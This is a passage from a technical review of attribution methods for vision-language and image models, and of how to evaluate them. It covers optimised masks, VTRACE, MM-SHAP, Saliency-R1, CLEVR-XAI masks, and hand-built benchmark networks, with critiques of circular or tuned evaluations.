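The rule always leaves out the first token of the answer, whose probability often drops because it sets the structure of the sentence. This is risky for yes-or-no questions. In "Yes, the traffic light is red", the word "Yes" already answers the question, and the model could predict "red" from "Yes" and the wording of the question. The rule may then find no token that depends on the image, even though the answer does.

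On MMStar, using the selected tokens gave a deletion area of 0.292 and an insertion area of 0.953, compared with 0.286 and 0.906 for the probability of the whole sentence, and 0.302 and 0.931 for keywords from a tagging tool. These differences are hard to interpret. If the test always tracks the selected tokens, it favours the maps computed for them, and if it tracks a different target for each variant, the areas are not comparable.

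### A mask optimised for its own test

To produce a map for this target score, Xing and colleagues search for a mask $M$ that solves

$$\min_M\; f\big(I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1-M)\big) - f\big(I \odot (1-M) + \tilde I \odot M\big) + g(M).$$

The mask is close to 0 in the regions it marks as important. The first term is the target score with those regions blurred, and the second is the target score with only those regions sharp. The penalty $g(M)$ keeps the marked area small and smooth, and includes a term that stabilizes the search and fades out as it proceeds. Computing one mask takes 7.4 seconds.

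They tested the method on the VLMs LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision (which processes images at several resolutions) and Cambrian (which combines several vision encoders). Besides MMStar, they used LLaVA-Bench (open-ended questions), CV-Bench (2,638 questions centred on vision) and MMVP (300 questions about images that the image-text model CLIP fails to distinguish). They removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions and kept only samples where every model's answer clearly depended on the image. This left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench.

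Each table entry gives deletion area / insertion area. IIA is related to integrated gradients. Neither IIA nor gradient-weighted attention applies to Cambrian, because some of its vision encoders are not transformers.

| Model | Benchmark | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted attention | IIA | Optimised mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | MMVP | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.366 / 0.811 |
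| LLaVA-1.5 | MMStar | 0.689 / 0.372 | 0.869 / 0.283 | 0.333 / 0.870 | 0.292 / 0.953 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CV-Bench | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.869 / 0.461 | 0.457 / 0.884 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Bench | 0.685 / 0.379 | 0.808 / 0.378 | 0.371 / 0.824 | 0.358 / 0.864 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MMVP | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.528 / 0.589 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.305 / 0.778 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MMStar | 0.406 / 0.550 | 0.575 / 0.620 | 0.621 / 0.578 | 0.317 / 0.870 |
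| LLaVA-OneVision | CV-Bench | 0.443 / 0.562 | 0.594 / 0.630 | 0.660 / 0.553 | 0.295 / 0.924 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-Bench | 0.334 / 0.549 | 0.589 / 0.655 | 0.541 / 0.612 | 0.301 / 0.803 |
| Cambrian | MMVP | 0.416 / 0.513 | n/a | n/a | 0.375 / 0.657 |
| Cambrian | MMStar | 0.391 / 0.656 | n/a | n/a | 0.334 / 0.860 |
| Cambrian | CV-Bench | 0.471 / 0.599 | n/a | n/a | 0.340 / 0.849 |
| Cambrian | LLaVA-Bench | 0.452 / 0.582 | n/a | n/a | 0.372 / 0.786 |

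The optimised mask wins all 24 comparisons, but some of the methods it beats do worse than chance. On LLaVA-1.5, gradient-weighted attention has a much larger deletion area than insertion area on every benchmark. If both tests use the same blurred fill, reversing its ranking would swap the two areas. On MMStar, the reversed map would then score 0.283 for deletion and 0.869 for insertion, close to the optimised mask. A ranking that is so consistently reversed contains a lot of information about the model. The method may give its highest scores to background patches in this architecture, or it may have been adapted incorrectly. In either case, beating it is only weak evidence for the optimised mask.

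The larger problem is that the test is circular, so a good result for the optimised mask mainly shows that the search succeeded. The search looks for regions that give a low target score when they are blurred and a high one when only they are sharp. The test then blurs and restores the same regions of the same image and tracks the same score. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention do not use scores from blurred images.

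Blurring the regions the mask marks lowers the probability of the selected words, so the mask is still useful to someone who wants to know which regions have that effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the mask predicts anything else about the model better than rival methods do.

Independent evidence would have to come from interventions not used in the search for the mask. One could replace the marked regions with generated content instead of blur, or remove random groups of patches and check whether the map predicts which removals do the most damage. One could also have the model write a new answer to the masked image and count how often the answer's meaning changes. Testing a mask optimised for LLaVA-1.5 on Cambrian would help show whether the mask reflects something specific to LLaVA-1.5 or just the location of the relevant object.

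Xing and colleagues draw conclusions about the models from the masks. After inspecting 100 samples, they report that models often get spatial and reasoning questions wrong despite focusing on the right region, and sometimes answer correctly while focusing on an irrelevant one. They also find that the vision architecture significantly affects the focus region (p = 0.0008), while the size of the language model does not (p = 0.121). But when the answer is correct and the mask highlights a seemingly irrelevant region, the model may have used irrelevant content, or the search may have found an unusual set of pixels whose blurring happens to disturb the model, and the deletion score would be good in both cases.

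The study measures how much models rely on images by blurring the image and recording how far the probability of the model's answer falls. For Cambrian, it fell by more than 70% in about 90% of samples. However, this probability is a product over tokens, so the probability of a 20-token answer falls by 71% if each token's probability falls by only 6%. Models that write longer answers will therefore tend to look more dependent on the image.

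### Adding up the paths through written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the image can affect the answer through that reasoning. Yuan and colleagues designed VTRACE to account for all of these effects.

It first estimates how much each earlier token $i$ contributes directly to each later token $j$. In every layer, attention adds an update $\Delta_j$ to the vector of token $j$. Let $\tilde f_i$ be the value vector of token $i$, after the layer's output projection, minus the average of such vectors for its modality. Subtracting the average removes what all image patches, or all words of the prompt, have in common. The contribution is

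$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\Big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)} \big\langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big\rangle\Big]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \rVert},$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. A token scores highly if what sets it apart points in the same direction as the update. The formula contains no gradient and no output probability. Like rollout, it can therefore reward a patch for changing parts of the vector that have no effect on the next word.

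VTRACE then adds up all paths. Suppose an officer's cap contributes 0.01 directly to the answer, 0.3 to the word "wearing" and 0.2 to "badge", and these words contribute 0.5 and 0.4 to the answer. The strongest path contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and all three together contribute 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. These numbers are invented, but the cap's rank in the real example also rose, from 164th to 51st when scored by the strongest path and to 2nd when scored by all paths.

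A response of several hundred tokens has far too many paths to list. Since influence runs only forwards, however, the sum has a closed form:

$$R = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1} \gamma^\tau \hat W^\tau = (\mathbf 1 - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - \mathbf 1.$$

Here $\hat W$ is $W$ divided by its largest entry, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\mathbf 1$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. Yuan and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$, so $\gamma$ does not reduce the weight of longer paths.

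Without a discount, the sum over all paths depends heavily on the number of paths. If every token contributes 0.01 to every later one, and 499 tokens lie between a patch and the answer, the patch's direct contribution is 0.01 but the sum over all paths is 1.43. The image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7% for direct contributions to 8.5% for all paths. Part of that rise may be due only to the image's position near the start of the sequence.

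VTRACE corrects for this in its final token scores by multiplying the sum of the paths leaving a token by one plus the sum of the paths arriving at it. In the example with equal contributions, every token then gets the same score. However, a patch also gets credit for information that merely passed through its position.

The last step makes image and text scores comparable. When the model correctly counted two dogs, the top ten tokens of two rival methods included no image patches at all. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the image's contribution is spread over many more tokens than the question's. VTRACE settles the balance by measuring how much the log-probability of the response falls when padding replaces the image tokens ($D_I$), the question tokens ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). It treats the two modalities as players and computes the image's Shapley value:

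$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T).$$

If the three drops are 20, 50 and 60, the image gets 15 and the text 45, so the image's share is 25%. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by one factor so they make up 25% of the total. The order of the scores within each modality stays the same.

### How well the rankings do

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. Besides the benchmarks introduced earlier, they used MathVerse, which tests visual mathematics, and VisualPuzzles, which has logic puzzles that need little background knowledge. The table shows VTRACE's area, with the best result from the other methods in brackets.

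| Benchmark | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.600 (0.563) | 0.352 (0.384) | 0.581 (0.554) | 0.180 (0.204) |
| MathVista | 0.662 (0.600) | 0.311 (0.354) | 0.647 (0.574) | 0.178 (0.241) |
| MMMU | 0.665 (0.627) | 0.379 (0.417) | 0.660 (0.629) | 0.159 (0.178) |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.645 (0.604) | 0.378 (0.413) | 0.619 (0.584) | 0.181 (0.212) |
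| MathVerse | 0.684 (0.644) | 0.296 (0.341) | 0.606 (0.568) | 0.187 (0.241) |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.557 (0.531) | 0.309 (0.324) | 0.571 (0.530) | 0.207 (0.255) |

VTRACE had the best score in every comparison in this table, mostly by modest margins. Rollout, one of the simplest methods compared, came second on image-only insertion for MMMU and MMMU-Pro. VTRACE's lead was less consistent with InternVL3.5-8B. For example, rollout had a higher image-only insertion area on VisualPuzzles (0.622 against 0.617).

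The ablation shows where the advantage comes from:

| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the average | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

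Most of the improvement comes from the indirect paths. Adding them also improved one of the competing methods, which suggests that their benefit does not depend on the details of $W$.

### A fixed text and a shared mask

Every step of the test measures the likelihood of the original response, whose words stay fixed. In one example, the task is to find the perimeter of a parallelogram with sides labeled "23 ft" and "16 ft". The response copies both lengths, calculates a perimeter of 78 and chooses option D. Once "23" and "16" are in the text, the model can probably predict most of the rest without the image. Blurring the labels should therefore lower the probability of the first "23" and the first "16" but hardly affect "78" or "D".

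The areas thus depend heavily on where the text first reports something visible. They do not show whether the model would have reached the same answer without those image regions. In the other example, blurring the cap can still change the vectors at "wearing" and "badge", and the test captures how this affects later words. But it cannot show whether the model would have written something else if it had not seen the cap.

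A region can also influence a response that never mentions it. On four MMStar questions, Yuan and colleagues compared each method's top 20% of patches with a map made by blurring one patch at a time. VTRACE did best on two questions, tied on one and came second on one. They concede that VTRACE can miss important regions that the written reasoning does not clearly reflect.

Having the model write a new response at every step would capture both routes, but it would be much slower, with up to 2,048 new tokens per step. The responses would also differ in wording, so the test would have to track something like the final answer instead of the likelihood of one text.

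The rescaling raises a milder version of the circularity objection because it and the test both measure how the likelihood of the response falls under masking. The overlap is complete for the question, which both mask with padding tokens, but only partial for the image, which the rescaling masks with padding and the test masks with blur. In the joint test, VTRACE therefore uses information that the other methods lack about how much masking each modality can lower the likelihood.

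The rescaling appears to have a small effect on the areas. It raises the joint insertion area by 0.008 and lowers the deletion area by 0.013, and it cannot affect the image-only results. It may matter more for MAS, which also scores the size of the attributions. On MAS, VTRACE's average lead in insertion is 18.4% in the joint test and 9.9% in the image-only test. Applying the same rescaling to the other methods would make the joint comparison fairer and would take three forward passes per response.

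### How much of an answer comes from the image

The image's share is informative because a map of the image explains little if the answer came mostly from the text. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) proposed measuring this share without using accuracy. If a model gets a question wrong both with and without the image, its accuracy does not change, even though it may have relied on the image and misread it. Similarly, a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably reject it without the photograph too.

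MM-SHAP computes a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every image patch and every text token, and compares the sums of their absolute values:

$$\text{image share} = \frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_I + \Phi_T}, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|, \quad \Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|.$$

In the first experiments, CLIP used both modalities about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and ALBEF, another vision-language transformer, relied more on the text.

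For models that write text, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, compute one set of Shapley values for each output token $t$. They divide each set by the sum of its absolute values, then average over the $n$ output tokens:

$$\phi_j = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}.$$

They tested four 7-billion-parameter VLMs on VQA, GQA and several image-caption matching tasks. The text contributed more than the image in every task. The image contributed more when the models explained an answer than when they gave one, and the difference was largest for step-by-step reasoning. This fits the parallelogram example, where the model reads the image while it writes the reasoning and can then take the answer from the text.

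The image's share depends on several choices. Dividing each token's attributions by their sum gives "is" as much weight as "red", even if no input affects "is" very much. Xing and colleagues would discard such tokens. Averaging before taking absolute values also lets contributions cancel, so a patch that contributes 0.4 to one word and −0.4 to another averages to zero.

MM-SHAP samples only about twice as many combinations as there are tokens, and taking absolute values turns the resulting random errors into apparent contributions. Because it uses similar numbers of image patches and text tokens, this error should push the result towards an even split between image and text. This makes the main finding, that text dominates, more convincing.

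VTRACE's image share would not always match MM-SHAP's. If one patch has a Shapley value of 0.5 and another has −0.5, MM-SHAP adds their absolute values and gets an image contribution of 1. VTRACE treats the whole image as a single player, so it could find a contribution of zero.

Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the inputs that contributed to a model's answer with those that contributed to its explanation of that answer. For most of the VLMs, the two matched less closely than in text-only language models. An attribution map of a whole response may therefore poorly reflect which inputs the answer itself depended on.

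### Maps as training signals

Some researchers use attribution maps to train VLMs and treat better accuracy as a sign that the maps are good. Yuan and colleagues did this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They weighted the 40% of response tokens that VTRACE ranked highest at 1.5 and the rest at 1. Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on eight benchmarks was 60.19 before training, 63.99 after ordinary GRPO and 65.27 after GRPO with VTRACE weights.

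The weights apply to words in the response, so the gain is not evidence that the image patches are ranked correctly. A comparison with a random 40% of tokens would show whether even the ranking of words contributed to the gain.

*Saliency-R1* uses image maps to reward a model during training. The maps add up the direct contributions of image tokens to the output scores and trace them through the written reasoning to the answer. One reward equals the share of the map that falls inside a human-drawn box, and others are for a correct answer and the right format. The share inside the box rose from 19.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 30.1%, compared with 25.3% after similar training without the map reward. Because the training rewarded this share, the increase does not show that the maps are faithful. The model could have learned to shift the direct contributions that the map measures while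 using the image much as before.

The accuracy results are more revealing, because the researchers repeated the training with other maps. These are the average scores over nine benchmarks:

| Map used for the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.1 |
| Plain attention | 67.8 |
| Direct contributions to the reasoning | 66.6 |
| Direct contributions to the answer | 66.6 |
| Direct contributions traced through the reasoning | 68.6 |

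In the paper's own deletion tests, maps of direct contributions did clearly better than raw attention. On image captions, removing the top 5% of pixels ranked by direct contributions left 71.0% of the normalised log-likelihood, compared with 84.4% for raw attention. But training with raw attention beat training without a map, while two of the three versions based on direct contributions did worse than no map. More faithful maps, at least as measured by deletion, therefore did not consistently lead to higher accuracy after training. More than half of the best version's gain over training without a map came from one benchmark, SalBench, which asks models to find the odd one out.

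The boxes could explain much of the improvement. They mark the part of the image that matters for each question, and even a crude map may convey some of that information to the model. Training with boxes from other questions would help separate the benefit of the boxes from that of the reward itself.

*Saliency-R1* also reports a test that does not involve maps. Adding noise inside the boxes lowered the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's, which suggests that training made the model rely more on those regions. Training could have had this effect even if the maps used for the reward were not very faithful.

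## Synthetic scenes in which the relevant objects are known

Human annotators drew the boxes that *Saliency-R1* used as a reward. Rendered scenes don't need annotators, because the program that places the objects and writes the question also records which objects the question involves. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used these records to test attribution maps in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, and a journal version followed in 2022. The test doesn't alter images, so it needs no fill for deleted regions. Unlike deletion tests, however, it assumes that the model answers from the objects the question is about.

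### From a question to a mask

CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 images in the style of CLEVR. Each contains 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey floor. The objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and many partly hide others. Arras and colleagues rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object, to identify each object's pixels.

The 39,761 simple questions ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object, as in "What is the small yellow sphere made of?". The reference region is that object. At the tested model's resolution of 128 × 128 pixels, it covers 428 pixels on average, or 2.6% of the image.

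The 100,000 complex questions also involve spatial relations, comparisons, counting, and the words "and" and "or". CLEVR stores each question as a functional program of 2 to 24 steps, in which each step works on the output of earlier ones. The *CLEVR-XAI* dataset page gives the example "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?". A program for it looks like this:

1. `scene` returns all objects.
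2. `filter_material` keeps the shiny ones.
3. `filter_shape` keeps the spheres among them.
4. `unique` returns the one object that is left.
5. `same_size` returns all other objects of that size.
6. `exist` answers "yes" if there are any.

Arras and colleagues saw no single correct way to choose the relevant objects from such a program, so they made four masks. The table shows the masks applied to their example scene for this kind of program. The last column gives the average number of objects over all complex questions.

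| Mask | Rule | Objects in the example | Mean number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Output of every `unique` step | Small brown sphere | 2.0 |
| Unique First-non-empty | Also the first non-empty set of objects when one reads the program backwards | Also the small grey cube, small purple cylinder and small cyan cube | 2.5 |
| Union | Output of every step after `scene` | Also the large purple cylinder | 4.8 |
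| All Objects | Everything except the floor | All | 6.5 |

The large purple cylinder is in the Union mask only because it is shiny, and the next step discards it. A program that filtered for spheres first and shiny objects second would give the same answer without ever selecting the cylinder. The Union mask therefore partly reflects the order of the generator's steps, which a neural network need not follow.

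Questions with "or" have programs with two branches. In one example, the first branch starts from the large objects and the second from the green ones. No step selects a single object, so there is no Unique mask. The first-non-empty mask uses the first non-empty set found when reading the program backwards, which here is the large purple cube on which the branches end. The Union mask covers two large cubes and a small green cylinder. For this reason, only 89,873 of the complex questions have a Unique mask, while 99,786 have first-non-empty and Union masks.

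### Relevance mass and relevance rank

Let $R_p \ge 0$ be the score of pixel $p$, and let $G$ be the set of pixels in the mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}.$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the scores. If the mask has $K$ pixels and $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the image, then

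$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}.$$

Suppose an image has ten pixels and the target object covers four of them. A map gives the object's pixels the scores 50, 30, 1 and 1, and the floor's pixels 8, 6, 2, 2, 0 and 0. The object's scores add up to 82 out of a total of 100, so the mass accuracy is 0.82. Two of the four highest scores (50, 30, 8 and 6) are on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5. If a faulty floor pixel scored 108 instead of 8, the mass accuracy would halve to 0.41, while the rank accuracy would stay the same.

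Earlier studies often used intersection over union, which applies a threshold to turn the map into a region, then divides the area where the region and the mask overlap by the total area they cover. With a threshold at half the maximum, the map in the example marks two pixels. Both are on the object, but the intersection over union is only 2/4 because the object's other two pixels are unmarked. A map must therefore fill the object's outline to score well. But a network may well recognise a sphere from a small part of its surface, and a faithful map would then highlight only that part. Mass accuracy doesn't penalise such a map, since a map with all its points on one pixel of the object scores 1.

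Arras and colleagues say the same of rank accuracy, but it has a milder form of the fault. It reaches 1 only if every pixel of the object scores higher than every pixel outside it. In the example, the map loses half its rank accuracy because two barely relevant object pixels score below faint noise on the floor.

A weakness of mass accuracy is that it depends on how one processes the scores. Squaring every score in the example raises the mass accuracy from 0.82 to 0.97 without changing the ranking or adding information about the model. This matters because most methods produce three scores per pixel, one per colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them, and summing the squares generally worked best for mass accuracy. The best version of the plain gradient also squared the gradient before this step, so its final scores were sums of fourth powers. A mass accuracy of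 0.85 therefore does not mean that 85% of the model's output came from the target. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise lists the processing of maps among the main factors that distort comparisons between methods.

### Ten methods on a Relation Network

The tested model was a Relation Network, which came close to the best published results on CLEVR at the time. Four convolutional layers process the image, and a recurrent network processes the question. The model then combines pairs of image positions with the question, adds up the results for all pairs, and outputs one of 28 answers. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones.

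Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods, treating excitation backpropagation as a special case of layer-wise relevance propagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance instead. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation let only positive signals through in the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map.

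The table shows mean accuracies over correctly answered questions. The results for complex questions exclude all counting questions. The bottom row is the approximate score of a map that ignores the image, calculated from the average mask size.

| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex, Unique, mass | Complex, Union, mass | Complex, All Objects, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
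| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
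| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Chance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With so many questions, sampling error is negligible, but all the maps explain a single trained network. Relevance propagation scores highest for every mask that depends on the question, and Deconvnet and Grad-CAM always score lowest. The ranking of the other methods is less stable. SmoothGrad has slightly higher mass accuracy than guided backpropagation on simple questions but much lower mass accuracy on complex ones.

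Object size strongly affects the scores. When Arras and colleagues kept only simple questions whose target covers more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and overtook guided backpropagation, which rose from 0.58 to 0.76. Relevance propagation rose only from 0.85 to 0.91. The model's confidence has a smaller effect. Among answers the model gave a probability above 0.99999, relevance propagation scored 0.90 and the gradient 0.51.

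Grad-CAM was handicapped by its low resolution, which has little to do with faithfulness. The last convolutional layer of this network has only 7 × 7 positions, so each cell of the map covers about 334 pixels, whereas a small target covers 189 on average. Even a map with all its mass in one cell centred on such a target could reach a mass accuracy of only about 0.57, and smoothly enlarging the map to the size of the image lowers this further. Resolution does not fully explain the low scores, because Grad-CAM reached only 0.29 even on the large targets. The same limit applies to any VLM whose image patches are large compared with the objects.

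### Tuning on the benchmark

Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and reported the best one, which they chose using the same questions that produced the final score. They acknowledge this and note that someone explaining a model in practice has no such benchmark for tuning. Variants of one method can differ more than the methods differ from each other.

Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the average colour as the baseline, which in CLEVR is a grey, but only 0.27 with the black baseline that its inventors had used. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the grey floor can receive attribution when the baseline is black. If the baseline is close to the floor's colour, the floor receives almost none, whatever the model does. The high score of 0.97 for All Objects is therefore partly due to a baseline that resembles the background,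 and such a baseline is rarely possible for a photograph. Arras and colleagues make a similar point about gradient times input, which they expect would have done better if they had shifted the pixel values to a mean of zero.

Relevance propagation also depended on its settings. Its best version passes relevance only along positive contributions in the hidden layers. If a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two inputs, all its relevance then goes to the first, instead of 1.5 times its relevance to the first and −0.5 times to the second. The version that keeps negative contributions in every layer did very poorly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found the same pattern in image classifiers, where relevance propagation can beat all other methods, but only with rules carefully chosen to suit the architecture. The mass accuracy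 of SmoothGrad and VarGrad would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings that SmoothGrad's inventors recommended.

Arras and colleagues chose their settings on the simple questions and kept them for the complex ones, which provides a partial check on overfitting. Relevance propagation's score with the Unique mask fell by only 0.03, so its lead does not come from fitting one set of questions. But both sets used the same images and network, and a different architecture could need different rules.

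### Does the model use the object in the question?

A developer using CLEVR-XAI knows where the answer is in the scene, but the benchmark tests faithfulness only if the model also took the answer from there. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour. Nothing else in the scene reveals an object's colour, so a model that reliably names it must have used some of that object's pixels. If the model used the target object less for other questions, the maps should fit the mask better on colour questions than on simple questions in general.

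Arras and colleagues found little difference. For relevance propagation, mass accuracy was 0.87 compared with 0.85; for integrated gradients, it was 0.70 compared with 0.71; and for guided backpropagation, it was 0.64 compared with 0.58. They conclude that the model mainly focuses on the target whatever the question.

The argument is convincing for colour questions even without any maps, but for the other types it relies on the methods that the benchmark is supposed to test. Still, the maps seem unlikely to fit the mask so well by accident. The convolutional layers process the image without the question, and a map that spread its score evenly over all objects would have a mass accuracy of only about 0.16. A score of 0.85 therefore means that the later layers treat the target differently from the other objects, and that the map reflects this.

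A low score is harder to interpret, since either the map or the mask could be wrong. When the Relation Network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, it answered "brown", and every method gave a mass accuracy of 0.0, with the relevance on a small brown cylinder. The maps probably showed correctly what the model had used, but they would have failed the test if the benchmark had included questions the model answered wrongly. In another case the model called a red ball brown, and relevance propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.88, which suggests that the model found the right object but misread its colour.

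For the simple questions, leaving out wrong answers removes most, but not all, of the cases where the model looks at the wrong object. Questions about size and material have only two possible answers, so a model that looks at the wrong object will still be right about half the time. This can affect only a few questions when accuracy is 98.2%, but it would be a serious problem for a VLM that answers 70% of them correctly.

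The mask can also be wrong in smaller ways. It leaves out shadows, although a shadow can reveal an object's shape, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge. Size is partly relative, so the model may use neighbouring objects to decide whether a cube is large.

The colour check concerns questions with one object, so it provides much less evidence about comparison questions. In the example with the shiny sphere, three other objects have the same size, and any one of them is enough to justify the answer "yes", just as any one of three cups would be for "Is there a cup?". A model could therefore stop at the first match, and a faithful map of that model would miss two of the four objects in the Unique First-non-empty mask. The Unique mask would contain none of the matches. The colour check cannot determine which of these masks is the better reference.

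Counting is harder still. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the Unique mask contains only the cube, not the objects the model has to count. Adding those objects helps, but an answer of "three" also depends on the absence of a fourth, and no pixels correspond to an absent object. Arras and colleagues left out all counting questions, about a third of the complex set, because the model answered them less reliably. They also left out existence questions whose answer is "no". Their results therefore don't cover these two kinds of reasoning, which visual benchmarks often test.

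A more direct way to check the assumption is to render the same scene without an object, which leaves no hole in the image to fill, and see whether the answer changes. *FunnyBirds* (2023) supports such removals for image classification. It has 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, and researchers can separately remove each bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. For CLEVR questions, researchers could remove, one at a time, the objects assumed to be irrelevant, and any whose removal changed the answer would belong in the mask for that model.

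### Networks with hand-set weights

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) list CLEVR-XAI among the benchmarks whose models might not use the features the designers intended. To demonstrate this, they trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the edge, and the other had two round shapes in similar places. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when given only the shapes at the edge. When given only the central shapes, it got one of the two wrong, so it had learned to ignore the centre.

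This example is more extreme than CLEVR because either shape was enough to solve the task and there were only two training images. CLEVR has 70,000 training images with randomly arranged objects, and the colour of an irrelevant object does not reveal the target's colour. The objection is stronger within a single object, because the mask treats the entire surface of a cube as relevant, while the network may use only its corners.

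Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the weights themselves. Their main network names the foreground colour that covers the most pixels. It detects a colour such as (255, 127, 0) with three small units, each of which outputs 1 if its channel has exactly the right value:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\big).$$

The result is 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Later layers add up these results, so every pixel of a given colour contributes exactly the same amount. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, highlighted the right pixels but gave positive scores to some and negative scores to adjacent pixels of similar colour. That is certainly a mistake in this network, but a trained network might treat those pixels differently. Passing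 the test does not show that a method works on other models, and Zhang and colleagues use it only to find methods that fail.

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional classifier whose classes follow logical rules, such as a pattern appearing at exactly one of two positions. They derived the correct attribution map by tracing influence back from the output. An "and" passes its full influence to each of its inputs, and an "or" divides its influence among its active inputs.

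Setting the weights by hand removes any doubt about what the model computes, but the correct map still depends on how one chooses to divide the credit. For the two cups, these rules give each cup a score of 1 for "Are there two cups?", which equals its necessity, and 0.5 for "Is there a cup?", which equals its Shapley value. Using either definition for both questions would give a different "ground truth" for the same network.

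Brandt and colleagues scored 14 methods with many metrics, including mass and rank accuracy:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Integrated gradients scored best, this time with a black baseline. Black suits this network because a value of zero means that a pattern is absent, whereas it was a poor baseline in CLEVR. The plain gradient ranked the relevant pixels almost perfectly but placed nearly half its mass on irrelevant ones. Brandt and colleagues note that the RISE maps seem to have an offset, which they could not explain. A likely cause is that RISE gives irrelevant pixels a nonzero score by design, which greatly lowers mass accuracy. The offset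 cannot explain the low rank accuracy, because adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking.

Individual maps are more informative than the averages. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, even at positions that don't matter to the rule, because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. On a CLEVR question about a yellow sphere, it could highlight other yellow things for the same reason. When an image belonged to a class because certain patterns were missing, none of the 14 methods fully showed this. Questions whose answer is "no" or an exact count raise the same difficulty.

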